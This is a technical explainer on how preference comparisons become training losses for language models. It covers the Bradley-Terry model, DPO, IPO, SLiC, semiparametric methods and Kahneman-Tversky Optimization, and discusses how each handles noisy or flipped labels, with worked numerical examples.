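# Learning from human preferences without a model of choice: loss aversion, robust losses and corrupted labels

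## How a model of human choice turns comparisons into a training loss

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. The prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred response together form a preference comparison. Developers use these comparisons to teach qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or good prose style, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one.

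Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss, so a judgment that one response is better must first be converted into a number. A structural choice model does this with a formula for the probability that a person picks each option, given the options' hidden values. Nearly all the standard methods use the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Researchers have since proposed methods that drop or loosen this formula, some because they doubt that people choose that way and others because they doubt the labels.

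### What a comparison records

The approach predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip they preferred. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than giving an absolute score.

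With language models the question is the same, though the reading takes longer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary label before training, so strong and slight preferences look the same. The preferred response may also be incorrect, because when both responses are wrong the label marks the less bad one.

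The labeller is often a language model rather than a person. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for the family of methods described below now take their labels from a strong language model that rates the outputs of other models. A formula for human choice then has to describe that model's ratings.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a hidden score r, here called its reward. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

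P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Put another way, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference of the two scores. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

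Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them. They take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. This is the reward model. They then adjust it so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the formula, the procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Since a sum is easier to handle than a product of many probabilities, they minimise the negative logarithm:

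loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(dispreferred)).

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the formula gives the recorded label a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

The reward model is only a means. The next step in the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to train the language model to write responses that score well. Left alone, this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it saw in training, and the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the language model from the start of this stage, the reference model, and charge a price for moving away from it:

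maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's, taken over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the models agree. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model but leaves it less room to increase reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method, with a penalty at every token, to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

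### From the reward model to DPO

The recipe is laborious. It needs a second model for the rewards, and the language model has to generate fresh text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model gives a response y the probability

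π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words: take the reference model and multiply up the responses with high reward. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another gains a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, in relative probability.

This solution is useless as it stands, because Z is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward instead:

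r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both. It cancels. What remains for each response is β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, a quantity known as the implicit reward. The implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one is the margin, and the DPO loss is

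loss = −log σ(margin).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate scorer. This means there is no reward model to train, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training. DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model give the same result only under certain conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines. For example, the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes the model can represent any probability distribution over responses, which a finite network cannot do. Lambert reports that DPO and its relatives perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons but remain widely used because they are much simpler.

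### One pair in numbers

In this example, a prompt has two responses, A and B, each about a hundred tokens long. A is labelled as the preferred response, and β = 0.1. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. The margin is therefore 0, the predicted probability of the label is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

After some training, the log-probability of A has risen from −50 to −42 and that of B has fallen from −48 to −60. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for A and 0.1 × (−12) = −1.2 for B, so the margin is 2.0. The model now gives the label a probability of 0.88, and the loss has dropped to 0.127.

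The slope of the loss determines how much further this pair moves the model. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, by an amount proportional to β × (1 − σ(margin)). The factor 1 − σ(margin) is the pair's weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out that every pair begins with a weight of one half, and the weight shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 2 it is 0.12, so further training on this pair changes the model little.

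Now reverse the label. Perhaps the annotator clicked the wrong button, and the record has B as the preferred response. The two models and the two texts are the same, but the margin changes sign:

| Margin | Probability given to the recorded label | Loss | Weight, 1 − σ(margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
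| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

With the correct label, the pair had a weight of 0.12. With the reversed label, it has a weight of 0.88, more than seven times as much, and its gradient pushes the model toward the wrong order. The ratio of the two weights is exp(margin), so the problem gets worse as the model improves. If training had raised the correct margin to 4, one reversed copy of the pair would outweigh 54 correct ones. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs where the model disagrees most with the label, whether the model or the label is wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) observes that when a pair is flipped, the error becomes a direct gradient on the model.

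Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that the language model could degenerate. The weight concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong, which is desirable if the labels are right. It also never exceeds 1, so no single pair can have unlimited influence.

A positive margin means only that the ratio between the two probabilities has moved towards the preferred response, relative to the reference model. If the log-probability of A had fallen by 10 and that of B by 30, the margin would again be 2, with the same loss and the same weight. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses may lose probability while the margin improves, and Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO training. The lost probability then goes to other text, which the comparison gives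 no information about.

### The label as a draw from a formula

Both losses assume the same model of how labels are generated, called Bradley-Terry. Each response has a score, the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that one is preferred to the other, and the label is drawn at random with that probability. Economists know this as the binary logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the preference loss as its maximum-likelihood estimate.

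The assumed model of choice determines how the loss handles disagreement. Suppose the data contain the same pair ten times, with A preferred nine times and B once. The pulls toward A and B balance when 9 × (1 − σ(margin)) = σ(margin), which happens at a margin of log 9, about 2.2, where the predicted probability of A is 90%. This is the right answer if people really do waver between the responses in that proportion. But the one odd label may come from a person with different tastes, or from a slip by somebody who prefers A like everyone else. The loss leads to 90% in all these cases because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Many preference datasets contain each pair only once, so there are no correct copies to offset a slip, and only what the trained model has learned from similar pairs can counteract it.

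### Three ways the story can fail

*The formula may be wrong.* There may be no set of scores whose differences give the right probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two such cases. Preferences can run in a circle because different qualities decide different comparisons, and annotators can want different things. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, when developers pool labels from many people, the score they estimate depends on how they sampled the comparisons and which loss they chose, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network does not help when no score differences fit the preferences. Methods that address this failure use losses that do not need Bradley-Terry to be true. An early example is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one.

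*People may judge by gains and losses.* The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so two excellent answers and two dreadful ones give the same probability if the gap is the same. Prospect theory, the account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds instead that people measure an outcome against a reference point and weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of equal size. (This reference point is a level of value and is unrelated to the frozen reference model.) *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a training loss on this idea, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The loss takes single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and it is designed to maximize the utility of what the model writes "instead of maximizing the log-likelihood of preferences".

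KTO therefore needs no formula for which of two responses a person will pick, but it still assumes a model of human utility. This model is a curve that converts a response's implicit reward, measured from the reference point, into the value a person feels it has. Whether this is a better assumption than Bradley-Terry depends on how well the curve fits human utility, and on whether the curve is what makes the method work.

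*The recorded label may not be the person's judgement.* The formula may describe the person well, but the label may be changed before it reaches the dataset. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model this by keeping Bradley-Terry for the true preference and then reversing the label with some probability ε below one half, the flip rate. Christiano and colleagues had earlier assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes however large the gap in reward. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of a choice stays between 5% and 95%, and a label that strongly contradicts the predicted preference has much less effect on training. The same adjustment to the DPO loss would cut the weight of a pair at a margin of −4 from 0.98 to 0.24.

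Some methods for handling bad labels correct the loss for a known flip rate. Others use a symmetric loss, whose values for a label and its reverse always add up to the same constant, so random flips tend to cancel out. Others weight, filter or relabel doubtful pairs. For example, *PLC-DPO* estimates whether each pair has a clean label, has a flipped label or is really a tie. Under corruption, someone may have chosen which labels to change, so researchers can't assume the flips are random and look for guarantees that hold whichever labels the attacker picks.

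Fixing one failure may not fix the others. The correction by Chowdhury and colleagues removes the average effect of random flips but still relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It is also not always clear which failure has occurred. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such a label accurately records what the annotator thought at the time, so there is no flip to correct, but training on it still teaches the model the wrong thing.

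## Losses that do not assume the choice model is true

DPO can be a sensible method even if people do not choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. Its loss measures how improbable the labels are under that formula, but it can also be justified as a loss for training a classifier. The classifier takes a prompt with two responses and guesses which one the label favours, using only the sign of the margin.

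Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of wrong guesses a classifier makes, because a small change to the model usually leaves that number unchanged and so gives no direction for improvement. The logistic loss is a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss. It is at least 0.693 for every pair the model puts in the wrong order.

### What a low loss guarantees about order

In October 2026 Wills and colleagues applied the classification reading to DPO. They measure contextual preference accuracy: how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. A tie earns half credit. Where people disagree, no classifier reaches 100%. If 70% of people prefer A to B, siding with A is right 70% of the time, and that is the best anyone can do on this pair. The bound is

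lost accuracy ≤ √2 × √(excess logistic loss).

Lost accuracy is how far a predictor's accuracy falls below the best possible accuracy, and excess loss is how far its average loss is above the lowest that any predictor could reach. A predictor with an excess loss of 0.02 can fall short of the best accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and one with an excess loss of 0.0002 by up to 2 points.

The proof considers one pair at a time. Let η be the true share of people who prefer A and q the share that the model predicts. The excess loss on the pair is the KL divergence between two coins with these probabilities, which is at least 2(η − q)² by Pinsker's inequality. The model loses accuracy only if q and η are on opposite sides of one half, and then it loses at most 2|η − q|. Together, these two inequalities give the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it. With η = 0.7 and q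 = 0.45, accuracy drops from 70% to 30%, a loss of 0.40, which is below the limit of 2|η − q| = 0.50.

This accuracy is a weak guarantee. Suppose the reference model gives B about 22,000 times the probability of A, and training shifts the ratio by a factor of 148 towards A. The pair counts as correct, but the model is still about 148 times as likely to write B as A. The measure also ignores every response outside the comparisons, so high accuracy does not show that the generated text has improved.

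### The triangle test

Whether Bradley-Terry can fit a set of preferences is a matter of arithmetic. Since the formula makes each log-odds a difference of two scores, the scores cancel round any three responses:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

Conversely, if the log-odds around every triangle sum to zero, one can give any one response a score of zero and score each other response by its log-odds against that one.

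Preferences can form a cycle, as when 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The log-odds are 0.85 each and sum to 2.54, whereas differences between scores would sum to zero. If the three pairs are equally common, the logistic loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and is 50% accurate. A classifier that judged each pair separately would reach 70%. The best ranking matches the majority on two of the three pairs, for an accuracy of 57%.

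Now suppose that 90% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer A to C. Nothing here is circular. But the first two log-odds are 2.2 each, so the formula requires 4.4 for A over C, which is 98.8%. The logistic loss settles on a compromise, about 84% for the two neighbouring pairs and 96% for A over C. All three probabilities are wrong and all three orders are right. As a model of choice, Bradley-Terry has failed, while as a classifier DPO has lost nothing. (The bound is loose here: the excess loss of 0.024 would have allowed a loss of 22 points.)

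A larger network cannot repair either case, because it still computes one score each for A, B and C, and the differences between three scores always sum to zero around a triangle. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average squared triangle sum over random triples. Excluding the network's own fitting error, the remaining excess loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, it is also at least 1/600 of the curl. These bounds differ by a factor of 25, so the curl shows that there is a minimum excess loss but gives only a rough idea of its size. Estimating the curl from data remains future work, and would be hard on datasets that label each pair only once.

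### IPO: a target for the margin

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) motivates Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) with a pair in which everyone prefers A to B. Bradley-Terry can give a probability of 1 that A is preferred only if the reward gap is infinite. The best model then gives B zero probability, however heavily β weights the penalty for leaving the reference model.

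A small sample of preference labels is often unanimous even though people's preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin keeps growing until training ends. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model had been a hidden safeguard against this, since in practice developers regularise it and its scores stay finite.

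They trace the trouble to what the method maximises. Under Bradley-Terry, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of beating another response, minus the KL penalty. On that scale, going from 98.2% to 99.3% is worth as much as going from 50% to 73%. IPO maximises the plain probability of winning instead. This never exceeds 1, so the penalty always counts for something. The resulting loss for a pair is

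loss = (log-ratio gap − 1/(2β))²,

where the log-ratio gap is the margin before multiplication by β. In terms of the margin, the target is 1/2. The pair in the earlier worked example had reached a margin of 2. DPO would go on pushing it up gently, while IPO would pull it back to 0.5.

IPO's target is the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the signal on pairs whose true gap is small and weakens it on pairs whose true gap is large. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach the target and still give the dispreferred response a higher probability. This is because the target is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant, which may be too small to overcome the reference model's initial bias towards that response.

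IPO doesn't assume a formula for how people choose, but it still gives each response a single score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as the usual penalised objective with a particular reward, the average rate at which a response beats the reference model's responses. If the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, their win rates in the 90% example are 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. In the 70% cycle all three have a win rate of 0.50, so IPO leaves the reference model unchanged.

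A win rate depends on the alternatives, however. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. B's average win rate is 0.62 against A's 0.60, because B does so well against C. IPO would then favour B, even though a majority prefers A to B. Social choice theorists call this average the Borda score. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, use it to rank language models on leaderboards, alongside a score based on a random walk between models. They note that no ranking method is best on every criterion. They study evaluation, but IPO's training objective also builds in a choice of ranking method, the Borda score.

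### SLiC: a hinge

An older method drops probabilities of choice altogether. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, train on

loss = max(0, δ − log P(preferred) + log P(dispreferred)) − λ log P(target text).

The first term is a hinge loss. Its slope is constant until the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the other's by δ, and zero after that. The loss uses the model's own probabilities, without a reference model, so when a pair satisfies the hinge, the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The second term keeps the model close to ordinary fine-tuning data or to its own best samples.

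The three losses differ most clearly on a pair with several labels. The table shows where each loss is lowest, with δ = 1 and without SLiC's second term.

| Labels for A and for B | DPO margin | IPO margin | SLiC lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | no limit | 0.5 | 1 or more |
| 9 and 1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 1 |

DPO reproduces the log-odds of the votes, and IPO reproduces how far the preferred response's share of votes exceeds one half. Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels therefore shrinks IPO's average target without reversing it. The hinge loss depends only on which response has the majority. The only part of the choice model that remains is a single number per response, here its log-probability.

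Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts. In human comparisons, a model with 770 million parameters beat an earlier 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% to 34%, but its summaries were somewhat longer, and the two models performed similarly when length was controlled. An 11-billion-parameter model also contributed to the result by ranking the small model's samples to make the training pairs. This ranker read both summaries at once, so it did not have to give each a score. It agreed with held-out human labels 73.2% of the time, against 71.3% for a reward model that scored summaries one by one. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on the human comparisons, summaries kept getting longer and training did not stabilize, although the best checkpoint did nearly as well when judged by the ranker.

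### Why a target might be necessary

IPO and SLiC both set a target for how far the preferred response should score above the other. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a loss needs such a target to guarantee anything about how a network orders responses. They compare a network's loss with the lowest that networks of its kind can reach, whereas the √2 bound compares it with the lowest that any predictor can reach. Suppose two responses are so alike that no network of this kind can give them more than slightly different scores, and the label always favours the second. A network that scores them equally has nearly the lowest logistic loss in its class but has not learned which is preferred, so being close to that minimum guarantees nothing about order. The √2 bound still holds here, but it is uninformative because the excess loss over the best possible predictor is 0.693,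 which is large enough for the bound to allow any accuracy.

"Necessary" here means necessary in the worst case. The example is extreme because it puts all the data on one pair of near-synonyms, where the wrong order does little harm. Mohri and Zhong also prove that the difficulty disappears on a finite dataset with consistent labels, provided the network can order every pair correctly and scale up its scores.

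Their remedy is to subtract a target γ from the margin before applying the loss. Every misordered pair then costs at least the loss at −γ, which gives

share of pairs misordered ≤ average shifted loss / loss at −γ.

For the logistic loss with γ = 2 the divisor is 2.13, so an average loss of 0.3 means that at most 14% of pairs are in the wrong order. This argument does not depend on how the labels arose, so the guarantee holds even if Bradley-Terry is false, though the loss may then never get low enough for the guarantee to be useful. The same argument applies to IPO's squared loss, because a misordered pair misses the target margin by at least 1/2 and so has a loss of at least 1/4.

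The shape of the loss matters when a network cannot reach the target. If score differences never exceed 1 and the target is 2, the logistic loss can at best guarantee that no more than 62% of pairs are misordered. A cubed hinge can lower that bound to 30% because it penalizes large errors much more heavily than small ones. In a test on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with γ = 1, final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubed hinge. A model that agrees with 99.7% of the labels has also reproduced nearly all the wrong ones among those it was scored on. Bounded losses, which tolerate label noise better, get the weakest guarantees in this framework.

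Mohri and Zhong's own method, SA-DPO, keeps the logistic loss and makes the target proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. They compared it with DPO and SimPO, a variant with a fixed target and no reference model. On the most ambiguous fifth of the UltraFeedback test pairs, SA-DPO was 70% accurate, SimPO 65% and DPO 59%. On clearly distinct pairs, the gap between SA-DPO and DPO was only 2.4 points. An automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's text to DPO's 58.5% of the time. SA-DPO still assigns one score to each response, and Mohri and Zhong state that no such method can capture cyclic preferences.

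### Leaving the link unknown

A further approach keeps the idea that scores generate choices and gives up only the logistic curve. The curve that turns a score difference into a probability is called the link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes

P(A over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B)),

where Φ can be any curve that never falls as the difference grows. Econometricians have long studied such models. Kallus proves that if the language model is able to represent the best solution, then a label depends on the prompt and the two responses only through the log-ratio gap. This is a single-index model: one number carries all the information, and the data determine the curve.

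When the curve is unknown, the data cannot determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and stretching the curve to match leaves all the choices unchanged. Kallus therefore limits in advance how far the model may move from the reference model and adjusts β after training to reach that limit.

He proposes three ways to train:

- PSPO sorts the pairs by their current gap, fits the rising curve that best predicts the labels, updates the language model with that curve held fixed, and repeats.
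- OSPO estimates the curve at each point from the labels of pairs with similar gaps. Its design makes the final model insensitive to small errors in the curve.
- RSPO needs no curve. It compares pairs with other pairs, so that a larger gap should go with a more probable choice. In practice this becomes a variant of DPO that applies the logistic loss to the sum of two pairs' margins.

Kallus tested these methods on simulated choices, varying how far the link departed from the logistic. At the largest departure, the link was nearly flat in the middle, as if people hardly noticed small differences. A score difference of 1 gave the higher-scored response a 56% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 2 gave it a 94% chance. With 1,000 training pairs and a small network, all the methods did well under the logistic link. As the link moved away from the logistic, DPO got worse, and so did RSPO,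 because it still uses a logistic loss. OSPO was best throughout, while PSPO stayed steady at a lower level.

A second test used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 5,000 prompts. DPO showed the same pattern, but this time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods and the other two were noisy. The labels came from a reward model and an artificial link, and the test was repeated only four times. The experiments show that assuming the wrong link can hurt DPO, but they don't measure how far the link in human choices differs from the logistic one.

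An unknown link can fit the triangle with 90% on all three sides, with a curve that rises to 90% and then levels off, as it would if one answer in ten were a slip. Kallus's convergence rates do not cover a perfectly flat stretch, because they require a curve that keeps rising. An unknown link still cannot fit the 70% cycle, because under any such link a majority for A over B means that A has the higher score. The three score differences around the cycle would then all be positive, but they must sum to zero.

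The choice model also assumes one link for all prompts and pairs. Kallus considers dropping this assumption too, letting each pair have its own link and requiring only that the majority favour the response with the higher score. Labels then give little information beyond the sign of each score difference, and DPO's logistic loss becomes a surrogate for the number of wrong signs, as in the classification reading. Many rewards have the same signs but differ in how much higher they score one response than another. Under the penalised objective, the sizes of these differences determine how far the language model should move, so it can learn every order correctly and still shift too much or too little probability towards the better response.

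## From loss aversion to a training loss: Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses instead of comparisons. The shape of its loss function comes from experiments on how people value gains and losses of money.

### The value function and the gambles behind it

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed a formula for the value that a person attaches to an outcome z. The person compares z with a reference point z0, such as their present wealth:

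v(z) = (z − z0)^0.88 for gains,

v(z) = −2.25 × (z0 − z)^0.88 for losses.

Under this formula a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.5. The factor 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. The exponent makes each additional dollar add slightly less value, so a gain of $200 has a value of 106, which is less than twice 57.5. A person with this curve prefers a sure $100 to an even chance of $200, but would rather risk losing $200 on a coin toss than lose $100 for certain.

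The numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee. A computer displayed a gamble, for example a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each amount, then did the same with a second, finer set. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount accepted and the highest rejected as the gamble's cash value. They used 56 such gambles, half with gains and half with losses. To measure loss aversion, they also asked how large a prize would make a coin toss acceptable if the other side meant losing a given amount. The median answer was $61 for a loss of $25, $202 for a loss of $100, and $280 for a loss of $150.

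They then fitted the curve to each student separately. The medians, 0.88 and 2.25, summarize the students' answers only loosely. If both sides of the coin count equally, a prize of about $250 is needed to offset a $100 loss on the fitted curve, well above the $202 that the students named. The students were also not very consistent. When they valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged 0.55.

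### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a class of training losses with similar ingredients, which they call human-aware losses. A loss belongs to the class if one can write it as

average of a × v(r − reference point) + constant.

Here r is the implicit reward of a response, and the reference point is the average implicit reward over some chosen distribution of responses. The value function v can be any function that never decreases, and a is a nonzero coefficient. The reference point may depend on the trained model or the reference model, but v, a and the constant cannot. The definition does not require loss aversion or any particular curvature. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms and don't claim that such a loss fully captures human behaviour.

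DPO fits the definition if one treats the dispreferred response as part of the prompt. The implicit reward of that response is then the reference point, and r minus the reference point is the margin. With v = log σ and a = −1, the formula is the DPO loss. The DPO curve is steeper for losses than for gains, with a slope of 0.88 at a margin of −2 and 0.12 at +2, which resembles loss aversion. But it keeps getting steeper as losses grow, toward a slope of 1, whereas the Tversky-Kahneman curve flattens.

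Showing that PPO-Clip, the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, fits the definition takes a little more work. PPO-Clip handles text token by token and gives each token an advantage, a number that is positive if the token did better than expected. Let q be the token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model at the previous step. If the advantage is positive, raising q improves the objective only up to a ceiling, for example 1.2. If the advantage is negative, lowering q improves the objective only down to a floor, for example 0.8. The implicit reward is log q, the value function is q with that ceiling or floor, and a is minus the advantage. The reference point is zero, which the definition permits because some mixture of the two models' outputs always has an average log q of zero.

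If the trained model and the reference model are identical, every implicit reward is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value for any such model. DPO's loss is always 0.693 in this case. SLiC's hinge loss is ruled out because it uses the model's own probabilities, so its value varies between models.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) also include GRPO in this class. GRPO is a successor of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. In their account, the common methods differ only in the shape of the curve and in the distribution that determines the reference point. Such a broad class gives little help in choosing among its members, but it did suggest an experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran PPO-Clip on fixed data without a reward model, using a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one. This crude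 version performed as well as DPO on all seven models they tried except the 30-billion-parameter one. With a suitable loss, labels of good and bad alone seemed to carry enough information.

### Building the KTO loss

KTO replaces dollars with the implicit reward, here without the factor β:

r = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

r is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, so at r = 5 the trained model is about 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the response. The equation behind DPO justifies treating r as an outcome for a person, even though the person reads a text and not a probability, because it ties this log-ratio to the true reward once the model is optimal. During training, r reflects only what the model has learned so far.

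DPO compares a response with a single dispreferred one. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have written to the same prompt. They therefore set the reference point z0 to the average of r over the trained model's own responses, which is the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model. This divergence starts at zero and is never negative.

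The exponent in the Tversky-Kahneman formula makes optimisation numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic curve σ. This curve is also concave above the reference point and convex below it, but it levels off completely at both ends, and a loss lowers the value by exactly as much as an equal gain raises it. The parameter β sets how fast the curve levels off. A response 10 nats above the reference point has a value of 0.73 if β is 0.1 and 0.99 if β is 0.5. In prospect theory's terms, a larger β means more risk aversion in gains and more risk seeking in losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a default, less for a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and up to 0.5 for one that already performs very well.

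Since the curve is symmetric, any loss aversion must come from elsewhere. KTO has two weights for it, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones. The full loss is the average over all examples of

λ_D − λ_D × σ(β(r − z0)) if the response is desirable,

λ_U − λ_U × σ(β(z0 − r)) if it is undesirable.

The first term in each line only keeps the loss from going below zero. The coefficient 2.25 applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas λ_U applies to any response marked bad, so the two weights do not quite correspond to that coefficient. The two ways of weighting agree once training has moved every desirable response above z0 and every undesirable one below it. Before that, a desirable response can be below z0 and still have the weight λ_D. Both weights are 1 by default, so the standard version of KTO has no loss aversion in its weights either.

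KTO suits data in which people rate responses one at a time, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Most research datasets consist of comparisons, so Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair and marked the preferred response desirable and the other undesirable. They call the assumption behind these labels naive. When both responses in a pair are poor, the better one is still marked desirable.

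KTO also leaves out prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities, on the grounds that users never see the full range of what a model might write.

### Estimating the reference point

Computing z0 exactly would require fresh text from the trained model at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the batch, pairing each prompt with the next prompt's response and the last prompt with the first response. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 6, −1, 4 and −1, the estimate is 2. If they have −3, 1, −2 and 0, the average is −1 and the estimate is 0.

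Using the matched responses would take less compute, because training already computes their log-ratios. But people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad responses, so their rewards tend to be extreme.

The estimate is biased for several reasons. The KL divergence is an average over what the trained model would write in response to a given prompt, while the batch contains texts from the dataset that answer other prompts. Replacing negative averages with zero reduces noise but raises the estimate. Training may also make undesirable text improbable after any prompt, which lowers the estimate. The same estimate is used for the whole batch, although the divergence varies between prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people give too much weight to the examples they have rated recently. That is a reason to tolerate some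 bias, but not evidence that the two biases are alike.

Ethayarajh and colleagues treat z0 as a constant when computing KTO's updates, to keep training stable. If gradients passed through z0, an update could raise the value of a desirable response by making the mismatched texts less likely, without making the response itself more likely. Because z0 is held constant, it affects only the size of each example's update. The label alone determines whether the update makes the response more likely (desirable) or less likely (undesirable).

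They also offer an intuition for why a moving reference point helps. Suppose training raises r for a desirable response from 2 to 5 but also raises the divergence z0 from 0 to 3. The difference r − z0 is still 2, so the loss has not improved. To lower the loss, training has to make good responses more likely without increasing the divergence as much. The argument is informal, since the updates treat z0 as a constant and so do not directly push the divergence down.

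Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting z0 to zero if the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the desirable responses, because the estimate of z0 then soon approaches zero. *LaneRoPE* (2026), which trains models to reason in several parallel streams, omits z0 to save computation.

### One example in numbers

Suppose a desirable response has r = 5, with z0 = 2, β = 0.1 and λ_D = 1. The response is 3 nats above the reference point, and multiplying this by β gives 0.3. Its value is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and its loss is 0.426. The update raises the response's log-probability in proportion to β × σ(0.3) × (1 − σ(0.3)). As in the DPO example, the weight leaves out the factor β, so it is 0.244, close to the maximum of 0.25.

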